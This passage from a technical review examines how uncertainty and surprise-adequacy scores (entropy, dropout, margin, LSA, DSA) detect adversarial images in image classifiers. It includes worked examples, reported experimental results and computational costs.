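The inner sum runs over the classes and the outer one over the positions. The base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits, with a maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. The detector moves the square from left to right and top to bottom, runs the classifier at each position, averages the entropies, and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold, by default 0.1 bits. This threshold is strict, since an image reaches it when the classifier assigns 0.987 to one class and 0.013 to another at every position.

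SMCE is an expected entropy, the average of the entropies at each mask position. It does not compare one position with another, so it does not measure how much confidence and labels fluctuate as the square moves, although Li and colleagues describe it that way. If four mask positions gave the probabilities from the earlier example, the image with a constant 0.55 would score 0.99 bits and the alternating image 0.29, even though the alternating image changes its label at every step. Measuring fluctuation would require subtracting SMCE from the entropy of the average output, as mutual information does.

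Li and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks. The results for five of them are below, using a 7 × 7 square and a classifier with 96% accuracy. The test sets held equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Attack | Accuracy | Adversarial images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
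|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 96.0% | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 90.0% | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 85.5% | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 76.0% | 75% | 23% |
| BIM | 62.5% | 81% | 56% |

The detector does well against attacks that stop soon after the label changes, but badly against BIM, where it flags more than half of the clean images. In a separate comparison of 1,800 clean images with 200 adversarial images from each of nine attacks, the SMCE values for BIM, PGD and two related attacks closely resembled those for the clean images.

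These figures also somewhat overstate how well a working detector would do, since Li and colleagues picked the best threshold for each attack, and a working detector does not know which attack it faces. The size of the square mattered little, with average detection accuracy over the ten attacks at 79% for a 3 × 3 square, 81% for 7 × 7 and 79% for 9 × 9. The quality of the classifier mattered much more, because a weak classifier's predictions are uncertain on clean images too. With a version of the same network that was only 80.8% accurate, average detection accuracy fell from 81% to 65%.

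The main gap in Li and colleagues' evaluation is that they did not report the softmax entropy of the uncovered image, so readers can't tell how much of the detector's success comes from the mask and how much a single ordinary run would have achieved. They compared their detector only with adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data so that the network learns to label them correctly. They reported 47% success against PGD for adversarial training and 76% for their detector, but the first figure measures how often the network labels images correctly under attack, while the second measures how often the detector correctly decides whether an image is adversarial.

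### What the extra passes cost

Monte Carlo dropout needed 10 to 50 runs of the network in these studies, instead of one. More passes make the estimates steadier, but only slowly, because the sampling error of an average falls with the square root of the number of passes, *k*. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many passes.

When dropout acts only near the output, as in the cats-and-dogs network, the earlier layers compute the same activations on every pass, so they can be run once and only the last step repeated. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, that step turns 512 activations into ten logits, and 20 repetitions take about 100,000 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the computation in a full pass. However, the resulting score reflects uncertainty about the last layer alone. Ensembles have to run every network in full, and ten networks also take ten rounds of training.

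Masking changes the input, so every layer has to run again for each position of the mask. If a 7 × 7 square moves one pixel at a time across a 32 × 32 image, it has 26 × 26 positions, which requires 676 runs. A 224 × 224 photograph would require 47,524. If the positions did not overlap, sixteen runs would be enough for the 32 × 32 image. Li and colleagues do not state the step size or the running time. However, the method works on any trained classifier, with or without dropout.

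The extra passes may help very little in catching ordinary mistakes. Schweighofer and colleagues rejected the images that networks were most uncertain about, from none up to half, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over four image collections. With ten dropout passes, rejecting by predictive entropy gave 86.6% and by mutual information 85.4%. The entropy of a single pass without dropout gave 87.0%, and the best measure they tried gave 87.2%.

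## How an attack raises uncertainty and can then lower it

The masking detector of Li and colleagues detected most JSMA and DeepFool images but barely distinguished BIM images from clean ones. These attacks differ mainly in how far they continue after the label changes. Softmax entropy rises as an attack moves an image towards the decision boundary. Once the image crosses it, further changes make the network more confident in the wrong label, and entropy falls.

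### One image at three points

Suppose a three-class network gives a clean image logits of 6, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. An attacker alters the image so that the first logit falls and the second rises. The table shows the image as it moves just past the decision boundary between these two classes and then well past it.

| | Clean | Just past the boundary | Well past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
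| Logits | 6, 2, 1 | 3.9, 4.1, 1 | 1, 9, 1 |
| Label | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Maximum probability | 0.976 | 0.537 | 0.9993 |
| Margin | 0.958 | 0.097 | 0.999 |
| Softmax entropy (nats) | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.006 |
| Loss | 0.02 | 0.82 | 8.0 |

An entropy threshold of 0.5 nats flags the image just past the boundary. The image well past the boundary has about a twentieth of the clean image's entropy, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag the clean image.

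When two classes hold nearly all the probability, the maximum probability is close to 1/(1 + e^(−|g|)), where *g* is the correct class's logit minus the wrong one's. This depends only on the size of *g*, so the network is as certain when it is wrong with *g* = −4 as when it is right with *g* = 4. In the example, *g* goes from 4 to −0.2 to −8. If *g* falls at a steady rate, an attacker has to move the image about twice the distance to the decision boundary before the network is as certain about it as it was about the clean image.

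Logits in real networks can change similarly. Goodfellow and colleagues traced a network's ten logits for a handwritten 4 as they varied the size of the FGSM step. The logits followed nearly straight segments. The wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes, and the predictions became extreme at large step sizes.

### Where the attacks stop

The loss in the table keeps rising as the image crosses the boundary, so an attack designed only to raise the loss tends to continue past it. BIM-B and PGD therefore tend to produce images with low entropy, while the minimal attacks BIM-A and DeepFool usually produce images near the entropy peak.

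FGSM with a fixed ε changes every pixel of every image by the same amount. An image that starts close to the decision boundary can end up far beyond it, while one that starts farther away may end up near the boundary or keep its correct label. A single setting of FGSM can therefore produce both uncertain and confident errors.

In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the parameter κ sets a minimum confidence. If the target logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ, the maximum softmax probability in a network with *C* classes is at least 1/(1 + (*C* − 1)e^(−κ)). With ten classes and κ = 10, this lower bound is about 0.9996.

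But a high loss doesn't guarantee low entropy. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, and an attack that accepts any wrong label may end with the probability split between two wrong classes. Logits of 1 for the correct class and 9 for each of two wrong classes give a loss of 8.7, higher than any in the table, but an entropy of 0.69 nats. A detector would still have a good chance of catching that image.

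### The same attack with opposite results

Goodfellow and colleagues measured how confident several networks were in the wrong labels they gave to FGSM images, using ε = 0.25 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. In the table's maxout networks, each neuron outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Network | Images mislabelled | Average confidence in the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers, MNIST | 99.9% | 79.3% |
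| Maxout network, MNIST | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout network after adversarial training, MNIST | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The radial basis function (RBF) network is the exception. Each of its outputs is high only near a learned centre, and the outputs don't have to sum to one, so its confidence can fall as low as 1.2%. Its confidence averaged 60.6% on clean images, which made low confidence a useful warning. But Goodfellow and colleagues found that RBF networks don't generalise well, and the deeper versions they tried to train had high error even on the training images.

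Their maxout results suggest that FGSM produces confident errors. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*. For each of four networks, they took 9,000 clean images that the network labelled correctly and attacked each image with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. They compared the margin with four scores from 50 or 100 dropout passes.

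Two of those scores count labels. The variation ratio is the share of passes whose label differs from the most common one. What this report calls label disagreement is the share whose label differs from the one the network gives without dropout. The table gives the average margin of the adversarial images and the ROC-AUC of each score for LeNet-5, a small network for MNIST, and MobileNet, a larger one for ImageNet.

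| Network and attack | Average margin | Margin | Label disagreement | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, BIM | 0.018 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| LeNet-5, Carlini-Wagner | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| LeNet-5, DeepFool | 0.186 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| LeNet-5, FGSM | 0.012 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
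| MobileNet, BIM | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| MobileNet, Carlini-Wagner | 0.085 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| MobileNet, DeepFool | 0.415 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| MobileNet, FGSM | 0.059 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The margin beat all four dropout scores in every row, and on two CIFAR-10 networks its ROC-AUC was at least 0.99 for every attack. The margin for clean images averaged 0.990 on LeNet-5 and 0.788 on MobileNet, so most adversarial images were easy to distinguish from clean ones.

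Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks gradually lower the correct class's probability and stop once another class overtakes it, for example at 0.49 against 0.51. Their FGSM images from LeNet-5 support this, with an average margin of 0.012 over 9,000 digits. One fixed step could hardly produce such a small average margin, so the attack must have adjusted the step size for each image. This made FGSM in effect a minimal attack in their experiment, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues used the same ε for every digit.

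DeepFool on MobileNet left a much larger average margin, and the margin's ROC-AUC fell to 0.79. DeepFool checks the label only after a full step, so a poor linear approximation could move an image some way past the boundary. All the ROC-AUC values are also somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues excluded the clean images that the networks misclassified, which tend to be uncertain.

Label disagreement did better than the variation ratio because dropout can undo a minimal attack. If the network gives the wrong label in an ordinary run but every dropout pass restores the correct one, the variation ratio is 0 and label disagreement is 1.

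More recent measurements show both patterns. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, compared the entropy of adversarial images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their attacks included FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks). Most attacks gave low entropy, and entropy fell as the loss rose. Weaker attacks such as DeepFool gave higher entropy. PGD images had a high error rate even when their entropy was very low, whereas clean images with low entropy were usually classified correctly.

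The link between loss and entropy follows partly from how they are calculated, since the loss past the decision boundary usually rises as the wrong class gains probability. But the measurements show that common attacks often go far enough past the boundary for this to matter.

### Adversarial images that look certain

Existing attacks had given Zhang and colleagues almost no adversarial images with a large margin and low label disagreement, the usual pattern for clean images. They therefore wrote a program, KuK, to search for such adversarial images. KuK starts from a correctly labelled image, makes 100 copies with random noise, and improves them over at most 50 generations by swapping pixels between good candidates and adding more noise. It first lowers the margin until the model mislabels a copy, then raises the margin while keeping the label wrong, and finally reduces label disagreement.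 As in the three-logit example, the image moves first to the boundary and then well past it.

From 200 starting images per network, KuK made 165 such adversarial images for NIN, a CIFAR-10 network, with an average margin of 0.981. It made 93 for ResNet-20, also trained on CIFAR-10, and 74 for MobileNet, but only one for LeNet-5. Confident errors were therefore possible on all four networks but much harder for this search to find on LeNet-5. KuK could change each pixel by up to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is almost ten times the common CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, so some of these images may look noisy.

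KuK also found 184 adversarial images for NIN that had a large margin but high label disagreement. Checking the margin would miss these images, but comparing the labels predicted under dropout with the ordinary label would catch them. A confident softmax output can still be unstable when neurons are switched off.

Existing detectors also performed worse on the new images. One detector makes small random changes to the network and counts how often the label changes. On NIN, it correctly classified 97.5% of the ordinary clean and adversarial images but only 5.5% of KuK's images, which included correctly labelled ones with unusual uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the similarity between this detector's score and label disagreement, but that can't be the whole explanation. Of the 615 images in the test, 176 were correctly labelled with low disagreement and 184 were adversarial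 with high disagreement. A detector that closely tracked label disagreement should have got most of these 360 images right, and they make up about 59% of the set.

Bayesian uncertainty can also look normal on an adversarial image. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, found that even simple uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial inputs in many of their tests. They used Gaussian processes, models that average over many possible functions and become less certain away from their training data. A year later, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, made low uncertainty a condition of the attack. They searched for the smallest L2 change that met two requirements:

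1. The classifier's confidence in the wrong label exceeds 0.95.
2. The classifier's uncertainty is no higher than it was on the clean input.

The attacks targeted Gaussian process classifiers on five two-class tasks: two from MNIST, two from Fashion-MNIST and one that separated spam from other email. Every attack changed the label, though confidence often ended just below the target, at about 0.948. Limiting uncertainty required very little extra change to the inputs. The average change rose from 0.029 to 0.030 for 3s and 8s and stayed at 0.053 for 1s and 9s.

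Grosse and colleagues then gave the same inputs to Bayesian neural networks, which they hadn't used to make the attack. These networks also mislabelled many of the inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty. When Carlini-Wagner images made on an ordinary network fooled the Bayesian networks, however, uncertainty was usually high. But those images were made with κ = 0.7, which guarantees a probability of only 0.67 with two classes, and a larger κ might have made the Bayesian networks more confident. The tasks were also small, with Gaussian processes trained on 750 examples, so the experiment shows that inputs can be mislabelled with low uncertainty but not how common such inputs would be on a large classifier.

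### Whether noise itself makes the network unsure

Another possible explanation is that the altered pixels make the network unsure because they are unfamiliar, wherever the image lies relative to the boundary. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, random noise raised dropout uncertainty about as much as attacks did. Ma and colleagues included altered images that still received the correct label, and they also report that their scores respond more to adversarial noise than to misclassification.

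That result fits the boundary explanation just as well. If an attack on the example image narrowly fails and leaves logits of 4.1, 3.9 and 1, the label stays correct but the entropy is still 0.79 nats. The score rises because the top two classes are nearly tied, regardless of which is slightly ahead.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested unfamiliarity more directly with images of pure Gaussian noise, which contain no object. They gave 10,000 of them to an MNIST maxout network, which assigned a probability above 0.5 to some digit in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those labels. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 assigned a probability above 0.5 to some class in 93.4% of cases, with an average confidence of 84.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this confidence to the networks' nearly linear behaviour, which makes predictions more extreme far from the training data.

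Pure noise is very different from a slightly altered photograph, so this does not rule out some effect from smaller changes. Zhang and colleagues provide a closer comparison with their tests of DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, two tools that change images at random in search of errors. The average margins of the resulting adversarial images ranged from 0.38 to 0.66, while all but two of the sixteen averages for the deliberate attacks were below 0.1. A single random change can move an image straight across the boundary, for example by cutting the correct class's probability from 0.99 to 0.10. If unfamiliar changes alone caused uncertainty, the model should not be so much more confident on these images.

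KuK's images support the same conclusion. With the same kind of noise and the same pixel limit, the program made both confident adversarial images for NIN and 58 correctly labelled images with an average margin of only 0.073. Noise can push an image towards the boundary or past it, and the image's position relative to the boundary explains the uncertainty better than the presence of noise does.

### Networks that make attacks harder

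How a network learns also affects how far an attack can get. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary supervised training with reinforcement learning, in which the network picks a label and receives a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. During reinforcement learning, the training program replaced the network's choice with a random label half of the time.

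Zou and colleagues attacked six-layer CIFAR-10 networks with 250 steps of PGD and a large L2 limit of 7.0. The supervised network kept 5.0% accuracy and the reinforcement-learning network 55.8%. Across a range of attack sizes, the reinforcement-learning network also had higher average softmax entropy than supervised networks with or without adversarial training, even on images it misclassified. To illustrate the difference, they give outputs of (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) for supervised learning, with an entropy of about 0.11 nats, and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for reinforcement learning, with an entropy of about 1.09 nats.

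The proposed explanation is that PGD makes less progress against the reinforcement-learning network. On the supervised network, gradients at successive steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. On the reinforcement-learning network, the similarity was low or negative, at around −0.2, and the gradients were about a sixth as large. The attack therefore tended to change direction and gain little at each step. PGD normally moves images far past the decision boundary, but here it may have left many near the boundary.

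This is weaker support for uncertainty as a warning score than it may seem. A detector needs adversarial images to score higher than clean ones, and a network that is less confident about everything does not provide that. Zou and colleagues report average entropy rather than a ROC-AUC. The resistance to attack also nearly disappeared when the attack used gradients more effectively or not at all:

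| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, supervised | Accuracy, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 limit 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, L∞ limit 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| Adaptive PGD from AutoAttack | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square, a random search without gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |

They measured entropy under PGD, so the stronger attacks may well produce confident errors on the same network.

Adversarial training also slows an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that over 20 steps of PGD, the average loss rose quickly in an ordinary network and slowly in two adversarially trained ones, one of which ended at 0.388. For a single image with that loss, the network would still give the correct class a probability of about 0.68, so the image would not have crossed the decision boundary. Against such networks, even an attack that runs for a fixed number of steps can leave many images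 uncertain or correctly labelled.

In a larger comparison, *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) paired 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same design. Under PGD, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were more confident when wrong than when right. The adversarially trained networks were less confident in their errors, so confidence helped to identify them. Under the Square attack, however, confidence was about as poor at identifying errors in the adversarially trained networks as in the ordinary ones. Square stops when the label changes, but images that keep their correct label may also have moved towards the decision boundary, which would make right and wrong predictions hard to distinguish by confidence.

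Better accuracy under attack does not ensure better uncertainty estimates either. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many adversarial training methods under the same conditions and measured how well rejecting uncertain images reduced the error rate. Several methods raised accuracy under attack but made the uncertainty ranking worse. A network trained with one of these methods makes fewer mistakes under attack, but a larger share of them can pass an uncertainty threshold.

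Sournac and colleagues responded by training an evidential classifier. Their training attack searches for the change to the image that most changes the logarithms of the classifier's Dirichlet parameters, and the network learns to keep them stable. They prove that if no logarithm changes by more than ρ, no class probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ρ), which is 1.22 when ρ = 0.1. This bound helps only on images where the network keeps ρ small. In their tests, the method balanced accuracy and uncertainty better than earlier forms of adversarial training.

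Networks trained against one kind of attack can do badly against another. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an adversarially trained network was less accurate than an undefended one at every strength of an attack that targeted the entropy of the output.

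## How likelihood surprise and distance surprise are computed

High-confidence attacks can evade uncertainty scores, but surprise scores depend on the activation trace rather than on confidence. Kim and colleagues defined two surprise scores, likelihood surprise (LSA) and distance surprise (DSA). The A stands for "adequacy", which in software testing means how well a set of tests does its job.

To prepare for either score, a program runs every training image through the trained network and stores its activation trace with the label the network predicts. It uses the predicted label even when that label is wrong, so a training 7 that the network mistakes for a 2 is stored with the 2s. For a new image, the program finds the trace and predicted class, then compares the trace mainly with the stored traces for that class. This matters because an altered 7 that the network labels a 2 may have a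 trace that is ordinary for the training set as a whole but very odd for a 2.

### Likelihood surprise

LSA measures how rare a trace is within its predicted class:

1. Choose a layer of the network.
2. Drop the neurons whose activations barely vary over the training images. Kim and colleagues dropped those with a variance below 0.00001.
3. Keep only the training traces of the predicted class.
4. Centre a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped bump, on each of these traces. The average height of the bumps at the new image's trace is the estimated density there.
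5. Take minus the natural logarithm of the density.

In symbols, with *a*(*x*) for the trace of image *x* and *n* for the number of training traces kept:

density(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *K*(*a*(*x*) − *a*(*xᵢ*))

LSA(*x*) = −ln density(*x*)

*K* is the Gaussian kernel, and its bandwidth sets how widely it spreads around each data point. Feinman and colleagues proposed using density to detect adversarial images.

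Most LSA programs use the density routine in the SciPy library. It gives the bumps the same shape as the cloud of training traces and scales them by Scott's Rule, which sets the factor at *n*^(−1/(*d* + 4)), where *d* is the number of neurons. According to SciPy's manual, the bandwidth influences the estimate much more than the shape of the kernel does.

The variance threshold also needs to be chosen carefully, because its effect depends on the scale of the activations. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023), in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, tried several values on layers of 128 neurons. On MNIST, a threshold of 0.00001 left 120 neurons, 0.001 left 70 and 0.01 left only four. On a network that classifies photographs of house numbers, a threshold of 0.001 left all 128.

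### Distance surprise

DSA replaces the density with two distances:

1. Among the training traces of the predicted class, find the one nearest to the new image's trace. This is the reference trace.
2. From the reference trace, find the nearest training trace of any other class.
3. Divide the distance in step 1 by the distance in step 2.

If *r* is the training image behind the reference trace and *s* is the one found in step 2:

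DSA(*x*) = ‖*a*(*x*) − *a*(*r*)‖ / ‖*a*(*r*) − *a*(*s*)‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Kim and colleagues reasoned that an image is surprising if it lies far from its own class compared with the gap between that class and its neighbours. Because DSA compares classes, it works only for classifiers, whereas LSA also works for a network that outputs a steering angle.

DSA has no bandwidth to set, and it can use every neuron in the network at once. Kim and colleagues could not compute LSA over all neurons because the calculation lost numerical precision.

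DSA also doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, because doubling every activation doubles both distances and leaves their ratio unchanged. The same doubling would raise LSA by *d* ln 2, or about 139 for a layer of 200 neurons. Within a single network, if one class's traces spread twice as widely as another's in all 200 directions, its typical images score about 139 higher on LSA, and a single threshold would flag that class far more often.

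### Four traces on a line

Suppose the chosen layer has one neuron, so each trace is a single number. Class A's training traces are 0 and 1, and class B's are 10 and 11.

The network labels a new image B, and the image's trace is at 6. The nearest B trace is at 10, a distance of 4. From 10, the nearest A trace is at 1, a distance of 9, so DSA is 4/9, or about 0.44. For LSA with a bandwidth of 1, the bumps at 10 and 11 have heights of 0.000134 and 0.0000015 at the new trace. Their average is about 0.000068, and LSA is the negative logarithm of that average, about 9.6.

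Another image labeled B has its trace at 9.8. Its DSA is 0.2/9, or about 0.02. The two bumps have heights of 0.391 and 0.194 at that point, which average 0.293, so its LSA is 1.2. The image at 6 is more surprising by both measures.

The scores differ more in how direction affects them. The table adds a third image, labeled B and located at 15, on the far side of class B from class A. The last column gives a variant of DSA from *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that measures the distance to the other class from the new image instead of from the reference trace.

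| Trace of the new image | LSA | DSA | Variant of DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 9.6 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

LSA is identical at 6 and 15 because both are equally far from the B traces, and DSA is nearly the same at both. Only the variant clearly separates an image that has drifted towards class A from one that has drifted away from it. Two studies that both report "DSA" may therefore have ranked their images differently if one of them used the variant.

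The bandwidth changes LSA a great deal, even in this small example. Scott's Rule gives 0.62 here.

| Bandwidth | LSA at 9.8 | LSA at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 32.9 |
| 0.62 | 1.0 | 22.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

DSA has a different weakness because it relies on single training traces. Suppose class B has 3,000 traces at 10, 3,000 at 11 and one stray at 5, perhaps from a badly written digit. The stray becomes the reference trace for the image at 6, and DSA falls from 0.44 to 0.25. LSA falls only from 9.6 to 9.1 because it averages over all 6,001 traces.

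### Test sets that cover a range of surprise

Kim and colleagues meant these scores mainly for choosing test images, and they argued that a good set ranges from images much like the training data to very unfamiliar ones. To measure this, they divide the range of scores into equal buckets and calculate surprise coverage, the share of buckets that contain at least one test image. With ten buckets between 0 and 1, images with a DSA of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.44 fall into two buckets, so coverage is 20%. A thousand near-identical images would fall into only one or two buckets.

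The tester has to set an upper limit because surprise has no maximum. On MNIST, Kim and colleagues used 1,000 buckets, with upper limits of 2,000 for LSA and 2 for DSA. The 10,000 clean test images covered 29.5% of the LSA buckets and 46.0% of the DSA buckets. After they added 1,000 adversarial images from each of five attacks, coverage rose to 62.0% and 72.3%. Neuron coverage, an older measure that counts how many neurons exceed a set activation, rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. But adding images can never lower coverage, and Kim and colleagues report no comparison with 5,000 more clean images, so some of the rise may come from simply having more images.

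The original buckets also started at 0, although LSA can be negative. LSA is the negative logarithm of a density, so it falls below 0 when the density exceeds 1, which can happen where traces are packed closely together. The 2023 article added a lower limit, which was −180 for the MNIST network.

Surprise coverage measures a set of images and gives little information about any one of them, since each image fills a single bucket. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) found that sorting images by raw surprise was often a better way to put those most likely to expose errors first than choosing images to fill new buckets.

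Kim and colleagues also used surprise to choose images for further training. In 2018 they retrained an MNIST network on 100 FGSM images at a time. Images from the lowest quarter of the DSA range brought accuracy on FGSM images to 15.6%, and images from the whole range brought it to 27.7%. When they repeated this for the 2023 article, the accuracies were 24.6% and 28.9%. Across their networks and attacks, the whole range still worked best more often than any narrower range, but the gains were mostly small and followed no consistent pattern. They now caution against using surprise alone to guide retraining.

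### Density in many dimensions

The line in the example had one dimension, but a layer of 200 neurons has 200. Kernel density estimates quickly lose accuracy as dimensions are added, because the same number of points has to fill a far larger space. According to *The curse of dimensionality*, an estimate that needs 100 points in one dimension needs 631 in three and 63,096 in eight to guarantee the same accuracy. An MNIST class has about 6,000 training images, which by that estimate is enough for five dimensions but not six.

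More training data hardly helps in high dimensions. *Multivariate kernel density estimation* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, gives an upper bound on the squared error that, for a reasonably smooth density, is proportional to *n*^(−4/(4 + *d*)), where *n* is the number of points and *d* is the number of dimensions. Ten times as many points would cut this bound by 84% in one dimension, but by only 4% in 200.

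A rough calculation shows why LSA loses much of its protection against stray traces when it goes from one dimension to 200. With 6,000 traces, Scott's Rule gives a factor of 0.18 in one dimension and 0.96 in 200, where each bump is almost as wide as the whole class. Yet the traces are still far apart. If the 200 activations varied independently and followed a normal distribution, two typical traces of the same class would be about 21 bandwidths apart. Bumps are so low at that distance that small differences in distance have a large effect. A trace that is one standard deviation closer than average, in squared distance, contributes more than a hundred million times as much to the density as an average one. The sum over 6,000 traces therefore depends on the nearest few, even if those are stray traces.

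A detector can still work with a poor density estimate, because it only needs to rank adversarial images above clean ones. Real activations also tend to vary together, so their traces may occupy far fewer than 200 dimensions.

That correlation also causes a numerical problem. SciPy's routine inverts the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. The inverse does not exist if a neuron never changes, if one neuron always copies another, or if there are no more traces than neurons. The last case seems to occur in the 2023 article, where LSA gave no result on CIFAR-100 when Kim and colleagues kept only 10% of the training images. That would leave about 50 traces per class for a layer of 64 neurons.

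Weiss and Tonella dealt with such failures by keeping only the neurons that vary most and adding a small number to the diagonal of the matrix. If the estimate still failed, their program returned a surprise of 0. LSA can be negative, so a user could easily mistake that 0 for an ordinary score.

### The cost of comparing with every training image

DSA searches the predicted class for the reference trace, then searches every other class from that trace, so each new image requires a distance for every training image. For MNIST's 10,000 test images and 60,000 training images, that means 600 million distances, each computed over every neuron in the trace. LSA searches only the predicted class, but it has to fit the density first.

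Weiss and Tonella timed several scores on MNIST, using traces of 1,600 activations:

| Score | Time for one test set |
|---|---|
| DSA | 1,060 seconds |
| LSA | 152 seconds |
| Mahalanobis distance | 60 seconds |
| Scores from one softmax output | 1 second |

Processing many images at once saves time but uses more memory. They calculate that DSA could need 98.3 gigabytes when eight parallel threads process 32 images each.

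In the DSA calculation, the distance from a reference trace to the nearest other class doesn't depend on the new image, so a program could compute it once for every training trace and store it. On MNIST, that would mean computing about 1.6 billion distances in advance, which would reduce the total computation only after about 30,000 new images. Precomputing might suit a detector that runs all day, but not a single test of 10,000 images.

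The Mahalanobis distance in the table is a surprise score that takes less computation. It measures how far a trace lies from the average trace of its predicted class, relative to how widely that class spreads in that direction. On the line, class B has a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the image at 6 scores 6.4 and the image at 9.8 scores 1.0. After computing the mean and the covariance matrix, a program no longer needs the training traces. In the 2023 article, this score ranked images much as LSA did on four classifiers, with rank correlations from 0.67 to 0.94. The correlation between LSA and DSA was 0.75 to 0.86 on three of the classifiers, but only 0.10 on CIFAR-10.

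### A faster version and a partial reproduction

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, tried to make both scores practical. They found 15 papers that had used surprise in experiments within about two years of the measure's publication. It remains in use, and *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) includes LSA and five variants of surprise among its 23 baselines for ordering test images.

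Their new program gives the same scores as the original. It handles whole arrays at once, processes several batches in parallel, and runs each image through the network once instead of twice. The time to compute DSA on the MNIST test set fell from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds on a desktop computer, and from 4 minutes 44 seconds to 13 seconds on a laptop. The time for LSA fell from 10 seconds to 4 on the laptop and stayed at 12 on the desktop. These times come from a single run and exclude preparation, such as fitting the density.

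Faster code still has to compare each image with every training trace, so Weiss and colleagues also tried keeping only some of the traces. They tested three ways to choose them:

- **Uniform sampling** picks traces at random.
- **Unsurprising-first sampling** keeps the traces with the lowest LSA in each class, to exclude strays like the one at 5 in the example.
- **Neighbour-free sampling** drops a trace if it lies very close to another of the same class that the program has already kept, since removing a near-duplicate barely changes the distances in DSA.

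They used only uniform sampling for LSA. Neighbour-free sampling would thin out the dense regions that a density estimate is meant to identify, and isolated points have little effect on the density anyway.

With a third of the training data, DSA's ROC-AUC for detecting adversarial images fell by less than 1% under uniform or neighbour-free sampling and by less than 2% under unsurprising-first sampling. LSA needed about half of the data to keep a good ROC-AUC. Uniform sampling, the simplest method, did as well as the more elaborate ones, but MNIST is unusually clean, and removing outliers may help more on noisy data.

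Weiss and colleagues also checked whether surprise separates altered images from clean ones. They trained 100 networks of the same design on MNIST, each from a different random start, and tested them on FGSM images and on images with realistic damage, such as changed contrast or added marks. They counted every altered image as a positive case, whether or not the network mislabelled it.

| Images and score | Average ROC-AUC | Highest minus lowest |
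|---|---|---|
| FGSM, DSA | 0.971 | 0.023 |
| FGSM, LSA | 0.924 | 0.081 |
| Damaged, DSA | 0.835 | 0.014 |
| Damaged, LSA | 0.779 | 0.037 |

The averages support the original claim that both scores rise on adversarial images. The reproduction is partial because Weiss and colleagues tested only FGSM, one of the five attacks Kim and colleagues had used on MNIST, and did not repeat the CIFAR-10 tests.

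LSA's results varied between networks that differed only in the randomness of their training, which was a new finding. On FGSM images, its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.882 to 0.963. The bandwidth affected both the average and the spread, and Scott's Rule was among the settings that kept the spread small. Weiss and colleagues recommend averaging LSA results over several trained networks. A study that trains only one could by chance find LSA several points better or worse than another score.

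## Why surprise scores miss some adversarial images

The reproduction by Weiss and colleagues covered one attack on MNIST, where both surprise scores worked well. The original experiments also covered four other attacks and the harder images of CIFAR-10. Most of those results were good too, but the results for separate layers include some clear failures.

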